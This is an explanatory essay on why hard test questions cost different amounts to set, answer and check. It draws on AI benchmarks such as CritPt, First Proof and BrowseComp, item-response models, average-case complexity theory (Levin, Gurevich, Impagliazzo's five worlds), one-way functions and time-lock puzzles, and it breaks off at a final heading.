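# Why a question can be harder to answer than to set: the costs of making and passing hard tests

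## What makes a test hard, and what it costs to set, answer and check one

Every test has a setter, who writes the question, and a solver, who tries to answer it. Either can be a person or a program. The setter also holds an answer key, the answer that will count as correct. The setter can usually take weeks, look things up, discard bad drafts and start from the answer, while the solver usually has a fixed time, few tools and no key. This imbalance is as old as examinations, and people who build tests for AI systems now depend on it because they keep needing harder questions.

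Take a physicist who spends 40 hours on a single problem, which candidates then get one hour to solve with pen and paper. The 40 hours is a realistic figure. CritPt is a set of 71 research-style physics problems for testing AI models, and Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, put the average at more than 40 hours of expert effort for each. A physicist drafts the problem with a detailed solution and then revises it with the project's coordinators, typically over three or more rounds and in extreme cases up to ten. Other physicists check the derivation, and a science writer edits the text. (The hour with pen and paper is invented for the example. CritPt's solvers are language models.)

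### Three costs and a budget

The physicist's 40 hours are the **setting cost**, which covers everything spent to produce a usable question, including failed drafts, trial runs and confirming the answer key. Having the idea may be a small part of it. *Creating Informatics Olympiad Tasks* (2008), a guide to writing problems for school programming contests, mentions write-ups, solutions, test data and final verification as work that comes after the idea. Discarded questions count too. Before testing AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped two (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). A model had immediately reduced one to a known result, and a model's search had found a reference from which the other followed quickly.

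The **answering cost** is what a solver must spend, in time, computation or money, to reach the right answer. For a solver that succeeds only some of the time, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and works one time in five, a right answer costs $10 on average. If attempts never work, the cost is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it leaves out the cost of identifying the right answer.

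The **checking cost** is what it takes to tell whether a submitted answer is right, and it varies widely. In CritPt, a script compares the submission with the key, normally under a 30-second limit. In First Proof, the submissions were full proofs, and about 30 mathematicians graded 39 of them, with two or three experts reading each.

The **answering budget** is the time, computation and tools that the solver may use. In the example it is an hour, a pen and some paper. In First Proof it was 24 hours for all ten problems, with limited internet access and no cap on how much text the systems could generate. Setters often design the question and the budget together. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Exam Length*, an article on how the society writes its four-hour professional exams, describes how committee members consider the time limit from the moment they start writing questions.

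### Difficulty needs a solver and a budget

Item difficulty, a term used by testing specialists, means how often solvers of a given ability fail a question under a given answering budget. It therefore depends on the solver and the budget as well as the question. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes using this to tell AI agents from people, by setting tasks that AI systems handle readily but humans cannot finish in the short time allowed.

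The simplest formula for the relation is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^-(s-d))

Here s is the solver's ability and d is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on s − d. When s equals d, the solver succeeds half the time, and each one-unit increase in s − d multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

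Suppose a candidate has s = 1, and a problem has d = 0 when candidates get three hours. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^-1), or about 73%. The examiner then cuts the time to one hour, and similar candidates succeed only about 27% of the time, which the same formula gives when d = 2. The shorter time limit alone has raised d by two units. These numbers are invented, and the model can't predict the size of such a shift, so somebody has to measure it by trying the question under both time limits.

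One could equally well leave d unchanged and say that the candidates' ability fell, as psychologists who study timed tests often do. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, argue that a test always measures ability at some particular speed. Pohl and von Davier (2018), in a commentary under the same title, discuss a version of the formula with an extra term for the gap between the speed the test requires and the speed at which the person works. The arithmetic is the same either way, and this section counts the shift as a change in d.

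Neither approach is quite enough, because a shorter time limit hurts some people more than others. Tijmstra and Bolsinova describe three imaginary test-takers whose ranking changes with the speed required. Hume reports a similar result from the AI company Anthropic in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Engineers taking a take-home test had to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. With a two-hour limit, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 (since superseded) matched the best human score. With no time limit, the fastest program by a human was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. A single shift in d can't describe this, because the extra time helped humans more than Claude.

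A similar problem arises even when the budget stays fixed, because two language models with the same overall score can do well on different groups of questions. The Rasch formula can't represent this, so *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for each pairing of language model and question. The formula is still a good first approximation, and most of what follows needs only its central idea, the gap between s and d.

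*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's difficulty for a given model as the least written reasoning the model needs to answer correctly, rather than counting its failures on a fixed budget. This is close to a measure of the work needed to answer, but it still applies only to one question and one model.

### Cheap to check, cheap to set

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, where filling the grid takes a long time but confirming that a filled grid obeys the rules is trivial. Setting a question can also take less work than answering it, so the two comparisons are easy to confuse, but the work needed to check an answer is a poor guide to the work needed to set the question.

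Setting a question and checking its answer can both take little work. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes generating two 1,000-digit primes, multiplying them and asking someone else to recover the primes. A computer can set this puzzle with very little work and check a proposed solution in a split second, but finding the solution is practically impossible. The physicist's problem is just as quick to check, but it takes 40 hours to set, while a candidate who succeeds solves it in one hour.

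Checking an answer can also be as hard as working it out. Wei points out that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. A program can set that question instantly. Some answers are much harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people.

First Proof's opening problem, in computability theory, was expensive to set and check but cheap to answer. Its two authors needed several days to find their solution. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced a proof for $13, and two referees accepted it with minor revisions, mainly because it failed to cite earlier work. This was a single attempt, so the average cost of a successful proof is uncertain, but even several failed attempts at that price would leave the answer cheap. Having two specialists read a research proof carefully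 would probably cost more than $13. In an earlier round, where participants ran their own systems and nobody graded formally, the organisers found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

Setters can sometimes make answers easier to check. As Wei notes, an answer key prepared in advance makes checking trivial for a competition problem, and good test cases do the same for many programming tasks. This moves work from checking to setting. Zhu and colleagues call their grading system labour-intensive to build, but once built it can grade any number of models. Preparing a solution in advance helps less with proofs. One AI system solved First Proof's fifth problem by a route quite different from the setters' own, so comparing the two solutions would not have settled whether the system's was right.

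Another reason to count the effort of setting a question separately is that a question can be very hard and still useless. *Ask-E* (2026), which has AI models write questions for other models, gives the example of guessing a number between one and a million. This takes a moment to set, but practically every solver fails it, so the result doesn't help distinguish good solvers from bad ones. It takes effort to write a question that better solvers get right and worse ones get wrong, and *Ask-E* treats writing such a question as harder than answering it. That may well be true near the top of the range, where the setter has to understand what separates two strong solvers, but it is plainly not true of every question.

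### Paid once, or at every attempt

A setter does the work of setting a question once, but each solver must do the work of answering it on every attempt, so a ratio of the two is misleading without the number of attempts. In the opening example, setting took 40 times as long as one candidate's answer. If 40 candidates sit the test, together they spend as many hours as the physicist did. With 1,000 candidates, they spend 25 times as many.

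Hume gives enough detail to compare setting time with answering time for a real test. Designing the take-home took two weeks, or about 80 working hours, and the original time limit was four hours. For one candidate, that is 20 hours of setting for each hour of answering. About 1,000 candidates completed it over the next year and a half. If each used the full four hours, they spent 4,000 hours in total, or 50 hours of answering for each hour of setting. Anyone who claims that a test took more effort to make than to pass therefore needs to say how many attempts they are counting.

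Some hard tests have to be set more than once. Hume had to redesign the test twice, first when Claude Opus 4 outperformed most applicants within the time limit, and again when Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them. CritPt also has a revised dataset now, as the testing company Artificial Analysis notes. How often a setter has to replace questions depends on how fast the solvers improve.

### Three sources of difficulty

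A question can be hard because of the *effort* spent searching for it and rejecting others, even if the setter had no special knowledge to begin with. Somebody writing a pub quiz may go through fifty facts to find one that the regulars don't know but will feel they should have known. Mathematics olympiads do the same thing on a larger scale. *USEMO Problem Development, Behind the Scenes* (vEnhance, 2020) describes how the organisers of one American contest collect proposals for five to ten weeks and then have volunteers try them out, to arrive at six problems.

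A test can also be hard because the setter holds a secret. Choosing the combination of a three-dial padlock takes a second. Someone who doesn't know it faces 1,000 possibilities and, at three seconds a try, may need 50 minutes. Cook's prime numbers work the same way, but with far too many possibilities to try them all. They rest on what mathematicians call a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

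A test can also be hard because of *limits on the solver*. Children aged eight and nine in England take a national multiplication check of 25 questions, going up to 12 × 12, with at most six seconds for each, according to the Department for Education. The limit is there to discourage children from working out an answer such as 7 × 8 by counting up in sevens, which they could do in a minute. The department chose six seconds after trying different time allowances with over 1,000 pupils, according to *Mathematics*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Catherine McKinnell, 2025). Most children cope with the limit. The Department for Education's *Multiplication tables check attainment* gives an average score of 21.6 out of 25 for 2026, and 42% of eligible pupils got full marks. Specialists call a test like this, where the time limit affects part of the score, a speeded test,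 as opposed to a power test, where time hardly matters.

Real questions combine these sources of difficulty, and the sources can overlap, since years of work on a problem can teach a setter something that others don't know. Richard Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, and then wrote a variant of it for First Proof. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the original solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might work on it for years. But the original solution was already in print, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that three of the four AI systems solved the variant, all by translating Schwartz's proof.

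## How hard a problem can be, given the effort spent finding it

A setter who has no secret can still go through many questions and keep the hardest. Average-case complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how hard a question this kind of search can find with a given amount of effort. Its theorems are about programs, but they make precise what examiners know from experience, that hard questions can take a lot of work to find and that finding one doesn't mean being able to answer it.

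The theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n^2 or n^3. NP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time, such as Sudoku on ever larger grids. Most computer scientists expect some problems in NP not to be in P, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence at 96%.

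Even a proof that every fast method fails on some questions might have little bearing on practice, because those questions could be so rare that nobody ever meets one, as Gurevich (1989) points out in *The Challenger-Solver game*. Gurevich's example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. No known method does this quickly for every network. For a random network, though, simple trial and error takes 197 steps on average to determine whether such a colouring exists, however large the network is. Large random networks contain many groups of four points that all link to one another. Three colours aren't enough for such a group, so the method soon runs into one and reports that no colouring exists.

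### The Challenger-Solver game

In Gurevich's game, a setter called Challenger repeatedly picks questions of one type at random, using a fixed procedure, and a solver tries to answer them. Very hard questions may exist, but the solver's task can still be easy if the setter needs an enormous amount of time to find them.

Suppose each question is a string of n zeros and ones, which the setter draws by tossing a coin n times. The solver's method takes 4^i steps on a string that begins with exactly i zeros. A string that begins with a one takes one step, a string that begins 01 takes four, and the string of all zeros takes 4^n. The chance of drawing at least i leading zeros is 1 in 2^i, so the setter needs about t = 2^i draws to get such a string. The solver then takes at least 4^i = t^2 steps to answer it.

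For i = 10, the setter makes 1,024 draws and the solver takes 1,048,576 steps. If the setter makes 2,048 draws and gets eleven zeros, the solver needs 4,194,304 steps, so doubling the setter's effort quadruples the solver's. The setter's advantage is real but limited, since the solver's time is only the square of the setter's. To force the solver to take 4^100 steps, the setter would have to make about 2^100 draws, which no computer can do.

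The setter in this example can recognise a hard string by looking at it. Most setters can't, and have to try a question out to learn how hard it is. If the setter has to run the solver's own method on one string after another until a single run reaches 4^10 steps, the search takes about 1.57 million steps on average. That is more than the 1,048,576 steps the solver needs for a string with ten zeros, so the setter no longer has an advantage. Much of the work of setting a real examination is of this kind, because setters use trial runs to find out which of their drafts are hard.

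### Why the mean misleads

A problem can be "easy on average" even when the solver's mean time is huge, as in Gurevich's example. With n = 30, the mean is about 1.6 billion steps per string. Two-thirds of that comes from the string of thirty zeros, which turns up about once in a billion draws. Half of all strings take one step, and three-quarters take four steps or fewer. Each extra digit doubles the mean but doesn't change these typical times.

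Gurevich therefore proposes using the median time over a batch of questions, which shows what the setter can usually achieve with a given number of draws. The mean mostly reflects extremely rare lucky draws. In 1,024 draws, the chance of at least one string with ten or more leading zeros is about 63%, and the chance of one with eleven or more is about 39%. The hardest string in a typical batch thus has ten leading zeros and takes 1,048,576 steps, in line with the t^2 rule.

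Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, reject the median time on a single question, because a method that is fast on 70% of questions and hopelessly slow on the other 30% would pass as fast. The same method fails the median test on a batch of just two questions, which has a 51% chance of including at least one slow question.

The standard definition comes from Levin, in *Average Case Complete Problems*, a two-page paper of 1986. Let T(x) be the number of steps the solver takes on question x, and let μ_n(x) be the probability that the setter draws x among questions of length n. In the form that Gurevich gives, T is *polynomial on average* if there is some ε > 0 for which

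Σ T(x)^ε · μ_n(x) = O(n),

where the sum runs over all x of length n, and O(n) means at most a constant times n. In words, some fixed root of the solver's time has a mean that grows no faster than the length of the question. In the example the square root is enough. The square root of 4^i is 2^i, and its mean works out at n/2 + 1, or just 16 for n = 30.

Taking a root also fixes another defect of the plain mean, so it isn't just a trick to get the desired answer. Bogdanov and Trevisan imagine a method that takes n^2 steps on every question of length n except one, on which it takes 2^n. If all 2^n questions are equally likely, the mean is small. On a machine that needs the square of the time, the one bad question takes 4^n steps, and the mean becomes exponential. Whether a problem counts as "easy" shouldn't depend on the choice of machine in this way, and under Levin's definition it doesn't.

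Bogdanov and Trevisan also give an equivalent version that is easier to picture. The chance that the solver needs more than t steps must be at most

p(n) / t^c

for some polynomial p and some constant c > 0. Slow questions may exist, but the slower they are, the rarer they must be. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, reads this as a trade-off between the two players: a setter who draws at random needs a time of at least some fixed power of t to find a question that costs the solver t, and so has at most a polynomial advantage. Levin had hinted at the same reading in the last lines of the 1986 paper, which compare random NP problems to "fair games" between those who supply questions and those who supply answers.

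### Setters who do more than draw at random

A real setter wouldn't choose questions at random, and a well-designed program might produce hard ones far more often than a random draw does. The theory therefore lets the setter use any procedure that runs in polynomial time. Goldreich argues in *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity* that this covers everything we may need to solve in real life, since some efficient process presumably produced it.

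Cunning helps the setter less than one might think. Levin described a puzzle made of square tiles with a letter at each corner, which can join only if their letters match. The solver gets a list of permitted tiles and a row already started, and has to complete a square. Levin proved that if this puzzle is easy on average when the setter picks the tiles in the row at random, then every NP problem is easy on average, provided its questions come from a distribution that is simple enough to calculate. Impagliazzo and Levin later extended this kind of result to every distribution that a fast program can produce. So if any fast program can generate hard NP questions, randomly drawn tiling puzzles are hard as well.

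This holds only if the setter's time is limited, because a setter with unlimited time could search for the hardest questions. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a distribution of questions such that any NP problem that is easy on average under it is also easy in the worst case. The difference between the average and worst case comes entirely from the time it takes to find the hard cases.

### Professor Grouse's revenge

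Impagliazzo explains what is at stake with a story about the mathematician Gauss as a schoolboy. His teacher, whom Impagliazzo calls Professor Grouse, tells the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss does it at once. Grouse becomes obsessed with finding a problem that will humiliate the boy in front of the class. Because Grouse must later present the answer, he can use only problems with short, easily checked solutions, that is, problems in NP. His chances of success depend on which of five possible worlds he lives in.

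| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it holds | No. Gauss can turn any way of checking answers into a way of finding them |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Only with an effort comparable to Gauss's own |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but Grouse can't answer the question either |
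| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Yes, and Grouse knows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Yes, and Grouse can agree on the problem and its answer with a favourite pupil while Gauss listens |

Public-key cryptography here means that two strangers can agree on a secret over a line that anyone can listen to. Nobody has proved which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in. In 1995 he thought Cryptomania was the closest, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because the evidence for it was mainly that people had failed to break a few systems in twenty years of trying.

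### A week to find, a day to solve

The effort of finding questions matters most in Heuristica, a world where hard questions exist but are intractable to find. In Impagliazzo's illustration, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss couldn't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss couldn't solve in a month. Grouse therefore has to search about 52 times as long to make Gauss work thirty times as long.

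Impagliazzo says that those figures assume some polynomial advantage for Gauss, "since Gauss is after all a genius", so they are not a consequence of the theory. The definition of Heuristica also permits Gurevich's example, in which the setter has the advantage and the solver's time is the square of the setter's. It rules out only an advantage that grows faster than any polynomial. In Heuristica, Grouse could just as well need a day to find a problem that takes Gauss a week.

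Heuristica may seem no different from Algorithmica for practical purposes, because nature has no reason to go looking for hard questions to annoy us. Impagliazzo doubts this, because solving one problem tends to raise another. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. Somebody spends time T thinking up problem 1 and 2T solving it, and the solution suggests problem 2. Reaching problem 2 has therefore taken 3T, and solving it may take 6T. That brings the total to 9T by the time problem 3 appears, and problem 3 may take 18T to solve. (Impagliazzo's paper prints 10T and 20T, but its own sums give 9T and 18T.)

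Each step triples the time spent so far. If T is one hour, it takes 19,683 hours to reach the tenth problem, and solving that problem may take another 39,366 hours, or four and a half years without a break. In Algorithmica, the time to solve a problem wouldn't depend on how anyone had arrived at it. A setter can use the chain to reach problems of any difficulty, but a problem never takes more than twice as long to solve as it took to reach. A research group that has followed a line of questions for years may likewise have problems that are very hard because so much work went into reaching them.

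Questions that come out of earlier work can be hard for a related reason. For example, an engineer designing a computer chip wants the smallest circuit that does a given job. In Heuristica, a fast method could correctly check what most circuits do, but the smallest circuits are unusual, and the method may fail on exactly those.

A solver can also fail by taking too long or by giving a wrong answer, just as someone sitting an examination can leave a question unfinished or get it wrong. Under Levin's definition of "easy on average", the solver is never wrong but sometimes takes very long. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) instead describes Heuristica as a world where fast methods are right on almost all questions. Impagliazzo didn't know whether these two versions of "easy on average" are equivalent.

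### Hard questions with an answer key

In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Impagliazzo considers this the worst of the five worlds. Most hard problems stay hard, and people can't even use them to keep secrets, because a friend can't solve them any more than an eavesdropper can.

In Minicrypt, Grouse can set Gauss a hard problem and know an answer to it. He takes a one-way function f, which is hard to reverse on typical outputs, picks x at random, and computes y = f(x). He then asks Gauss to find any input that f turns into y, already knowing that x is one.

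Such a question is a hard solved problem, meaning that the setter has a solution but others would find the problem hard to solve. Gurevich describes how a bank could use one. A customer who deposits something valuable leaves a logical formula with the clerk and keeps a set of true-or-false values that makes the formula true. To collect the deposit, the customer presents the values, and the clerk checks them against the formula. A dishonest clerk can't give the values away before then, because the clerk has only the formula.

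A program that generates hard problems along with their solutions exists if and only if a one-way function exists. Gurevich credits this observation to Impagliazzo.

Grouse's procedure already proves one direction: given a one-way function, a setter can generate as many hard solved problems as needed.

For the other direction, suppose that some fast program G generates hard solved problems. G takes random bits r and produces a question q with a correct answer w. Define a function f that runs G on r and outputs only q. Since G is fast, f is easy to compute. Now suppose that somebody could reverse f. Given q, they could find bits r' for which f(r') = q, and running G on r' would produce q again with a correct answer. Since r' may differ from r, this answer may differ from w, but any correct answer will do. Reversing f is therefore at least as hard as answering the questions, which are hard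 by assumption, so f is one-way.

The secret in such a program is the random bits. A solver who knows the program and learns the bits can rerun it and read off the answer. If the program uses only 20 random bits, the solver can try all 1,048,576 combinations.

This equivalence applies to non-quantum computers and messages. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) explains that some cryptography using quantum states may be possible even if one-way functions don't exist.

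### Does it help to know that a solution exists?

In the Challenger-Solver game, unlike in an examination, the setter may pose a question that has no answer. There may be no fast way to tell, so the solver's failure proves nothing. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2019), in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, ask whether the game becomes easier if the setter may pose only questions that have solutions.

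The survey *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) describes two natural ways for a setter to be sure that a question has a solution. The setter can produce the question and a solution together, which requires a one-way function, or choose a type of problem in which every question has a solution. An example of the second is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Mathematicians have proved that every finite game has one, so a setter can write down any such game and ask for an equilibrium without knowing one.

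Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved that if NP contains problems that are hard on average, then one-way functions exist, or some type of problem in which every question has a solution is hard on average, or both. So Grouse can do a little better in Pessiland than he does in Impagliazzo's story. He still can't answer his own question, but he can be certain it has an answer and can check any answer Gauss offers.

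The theorem shows that hard questions with guaranteed solutions exist if hard questions exist at all. These may be quite different from the original ones, so the theorem doesn't show that the guarantee is worthless to a candidate. The proof also starts from a problem that is hard at every sufficiently large size, but produces one that is guaranteed to be hard only at infinitely many sizes, possibly with easy sizes in between.

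In the same work, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam studied whether an oral examiner, who can ask follow-up questions, could set a hard test in a world where no single question is hard. In their model, the examiner's questions are random strings, and a rule decides from the record of the conversation whether the candidate passes. They proved that if a hard examination of this kind exists with a fixed number of rounds, then NP contains a problem that is hard on average. The proof has two cases. If one-way functions exist, the setter can build a hard single question from them. If they don't, a known method for reducing the number of rounds keeps the examination hard. The theorem requires the number of rounds to stay fixed as the questions get longer, so it doesn't cover an examiner who asks more and more questions.

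### What carries over to real examinations

These results all describe how fast the solver's time grows as questions get longer or the setter searches for longer. An examination has only a handful of questions of fixed length, so the theory doesn't rule out any particular ratio between the setter's time and the solver's, including the physicist's 40 hours to the candidate's one. A polynomial advantage can also be enormous in practice. In Gurevich's example, the solver took about 1,000 steps for each of the setter's 1,024 draws, and the game still counts as fair under the theory.

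A method that takes n^100 steps also counts as fast in the theory, although it would need about 10^30 steps for n = 2. Impagliazzo sets such matters aside, and also assumes that if a fast method exists, people know it. That assumption matters a lot in an examination, where a question can be hard simply because the candidates haven't learned the method. The definition of Heuristica requires a fast method for each way of generating questions, but the method can differ from one to the next. The solver can therefore tailor it to the setter's procedure, which a candidate facing a new examiner can't do.

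Answers also have to be quick to check. CritPt's physics problems meet this requirement, but essays and the prose proofs in First Proof don't. Proofs in a formal language do, because a computer can check them line by line. Impagliazzo notes that in Algorithmica computers could find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write the proof down.

Even for problems that meet all these conditions, the theory seldom establishes whether a particular kind of question is hard. Levin's tiling puzzle has a natural way of drawing questions, but nobody sets it in examinations. Familiar problems are hard on average if any problems are, but perhaps only when the setter draws the questions in a very contrived way. Bogdanov and Trevisan count the lack of results about natural problems with naturally drawn questions among the main gaps in the subject.

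The largest gap is that nobody has ruled out Heuristica, a world where hard questions exist but are hard to find. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier version of that task, which concerns a wider class of problems that includes NP and the search for smallest circuits. Even this version is open. The best result, by Shuichi Hirahara, is that if every problem in the wider class is easy on average, then each can be solved for all questions of length n in about 2^(n/log n) steps, give or take a constant factor in the exponent. For n = 1,000, the exponent would be some multiple of 100, compared with 1,000 for a search through every string of that length. So if hard questions in this class are hard to find, even the hardest must be somewhat easier than they look.

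Assumptions about hardness can also turn out to be false. Solving a 3-SAT problem means finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Theorists based many other results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that, for any method, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to n. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with a method that an AI model had discovered. OpenAI had announced its own refutation the day before the paper appeared.

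A setter who relies on 3-SAT has no reason to change anything yet, though. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its method does no better than trying every combination unless a question has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, which is more than any computer could store.

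## Questions built backwards from a known answer

Professor Grouse could start from an answer and build a hard problem for Gauss from it. Setters of real questions do the same, which can save them nearly all the work of setting a question. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the letter and number series in IQ tests as an example. The setter thinks of a rule and writes out some terms, and the solver has to find the rule from those terms.

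Building a question from a known answer is only useful if it takes much less work than finding the answer from the question. There are several reasons why it might, and they affect which solvers will succeed.

### Two primes and their product

Cook's puzzle with two 1,000-digit primes is easier to follow with smaller numbers. Suppose the setter picks the primes 7,907 and 7,919. Multiplying them takes 16 single-digit multiplications and some addition, and gives 62,615,533. A solver who divides this by each prime in turn, starting with 2, needs 999 divisions to find a factor.

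The gap between the setter's work and the solver's widens quickly as the primes get longer. Each extra digit in both primes gives the solver nearly ten times as many divisors to try, while the setter goes from 16 single-digit multiplications for four-digit primes to 25 for five-digit primes and 36 for six-digit primes. Solvers know much better methods than trying every prime, but no published method would let an ordinary computer factor the product of two randomly chosen 1,000-digit primes.

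Such large primes are easy to find. About one in 1,150 odd numbers of that length is prime, and a computer can test whether a number is prime without factoring it. The setter draws odd numbers at random until one passes, then repeats this for the second prime.

Drawing the two primes at random matters. The primes 7,907 and 7,919 are neighbours in the list of primes, and a solver who suspects that the factors are close together can factor their product, 62,615,533, almost immediately. Its square root is just under 7,913, and the square of 7,913 is 62,615,569, which exceeds the product by 36, or 6^2. The factors are therefore 7,913 − 6 and 7,913 + 6. So starting from the answer doesn't guarantee a hard question. The setter also has to avoid answers that a shortcut would reveal, and can only avoid the shortcuts they know about.

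### A puzzle that takes a set time

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it before a certain time. For example, a bidder could seal a bid until the auction closes. One way is to encrypt the message with a fairly short key, throw the key away and let the solver try every possible key. Rivest and colleagues reject this because a thousand computers can split the keys between them and finish a thousand times sooner, and because a lucky solver may find the right key early.

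Their own puzzle uses repeated squaring. In a small version, the setter multiplies 11 by 23 and publishes the product, n = 253. The solver has to start from 2 and square ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 253. The first two squarings give 4 and 16. The third gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. The full list is

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71,

so the answer is 71.

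Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The setter knows the factors of 253 and can calculate φ(n) = (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. By Euler's theorem, 2^220 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 253, so the setter can subtract 220 from the exponent as often as possible without changing the remainder. Since 1,024 = 4 × 220 + 144, the setter only needs 2^144, which is 2^128 × 2^16. These leave remainders of 36 and 9. Their product is 324, which again leaves a remainder of 71.

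This takes seven squarings and one multiplication, so the setter saves hardly any work. The setter saves much more on longer puzzles. If the solver has to square a million times, the setter first works out that 2^1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 56 when divided by 220, and then that 2^56 leaves 163 when divided by 253. The whole calculation takes about thirty steps.

With numbers this small, the solver has a shortcut too. The 21st squaring gives 4 again, so the list repeats every twenty steps and the millionth entry is the same as the twentieth. Rivest and colleagues expect that large, randomly chosen primes will almost never produce a cycle short enough to help the solver.

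Suppose that n has 2,048 binary digits and the solver's computer can do a million squarings a second. A puzzle that takes a day to solve then requires 86.4 billion squarings, while the setter needs only about 3,000 steps to make it. Extending the puzzle to two days adds about one step to the setter's work.

To lock a message, the setter encrypts it with a long key and publishes the sum of that key and the answer to the puzzle. The setter then erases the two primes, and after that has no shortcut either. In the small version, a setter whose key was 100 would publish 171, and a solver who had reached 71 would subtract it to get the key.

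Using many computers at once doesn't help much, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before, whereas in the factoring example 999 people could do the 999 divisions at the same time. A faster computer does help, and several computers may be able to share a little of the work within each squaring. Many computers could also work together on factoring n, which would give the solver the setter's shortcut, but with large enough primes factoring takes far longer than the squarings. Nobody has proved that the squarings have to happen one after another. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that they knew of "no obvious way" to spread most of the work over many machines.

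The setter also has to guess how fast the solver's computer will be. Rivest and colleagues say the setter can control the solution time only approximately, and they recommend the method mainly for puzzles that take less than a month. But they also set a much longer one, LCS35. In a 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated two separate groups that had recently solved it.

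### A fact and a list of clues

Question writers can also start from the answer without using mathematics. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI systems can find information on the web. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how the writers of its 1,266 questions each began with a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. They then had to check that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that existing AI models failed the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. The answers are short and easy to verify.

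Suppose ten million people have web pages about them, and each clue in a question is true of one person in 25, independently of the other clues. The setter can take six clues from one person's page, but the solver doesn't know whose page to look for, and searching for any one clue leaves 400,000 candidates.

The setter knows that the chosen person fits the clues, but not whether anyone else does. With the same numbers as before, five clues also fit about one other person on average, and the chance of at least one rival is 64%. A sixth clue lowers that chance to 4%. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because a number has only one set of prime factors. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer set of questions of the same kind, had several language models propose alternative answers, and people then checked by hand whether any of them met every condition. Such checks offset part of the effort the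 setter saved by starting from the answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a trial in which people tried to answer BrowseComp questions using only web search. They could give up on a question only after spending at least two hours on it, and they solved 30%. The questions are therefore much harder than the ten-minute rule alone would guarantee.

The AI systems that the writers used as a filter started at about zero by design. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), these were ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research. By May 2026, *LiveBrowseComp* had tested eleven models with identical search tools, and they scored from 51.4% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 77.3% (ByteDance's Seed 2.0). Stronger models have come out since then.

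Some of this progress has little to do with searching. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts without any search tools, and 73% with them. More than half of the models' search queries contained information that came from their own reasoning rather than from search results. A model can think of a likely answer and then check it against the clues, which is a good strategy because answers are easy to check. It would not work with 1,000-digit primes, where no guess has a realistic chance of being right.

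When the researchers removed every document that supported the correct answer, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8%, well below its score without search. It apparently dropped correct guesses because it couldn't confirm them.

Every question in *LiveBrowseComp* therefore depends on a fact from the 90 days before the set was made. The eleven models all scored below 2% without search and between 28% and 43.2% with it. People solved 31%, about the same as on BrowseComp, so the new questions were probably no harder to research, but the models could no longer rely on facts from their training.

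### What number am I thinking of?

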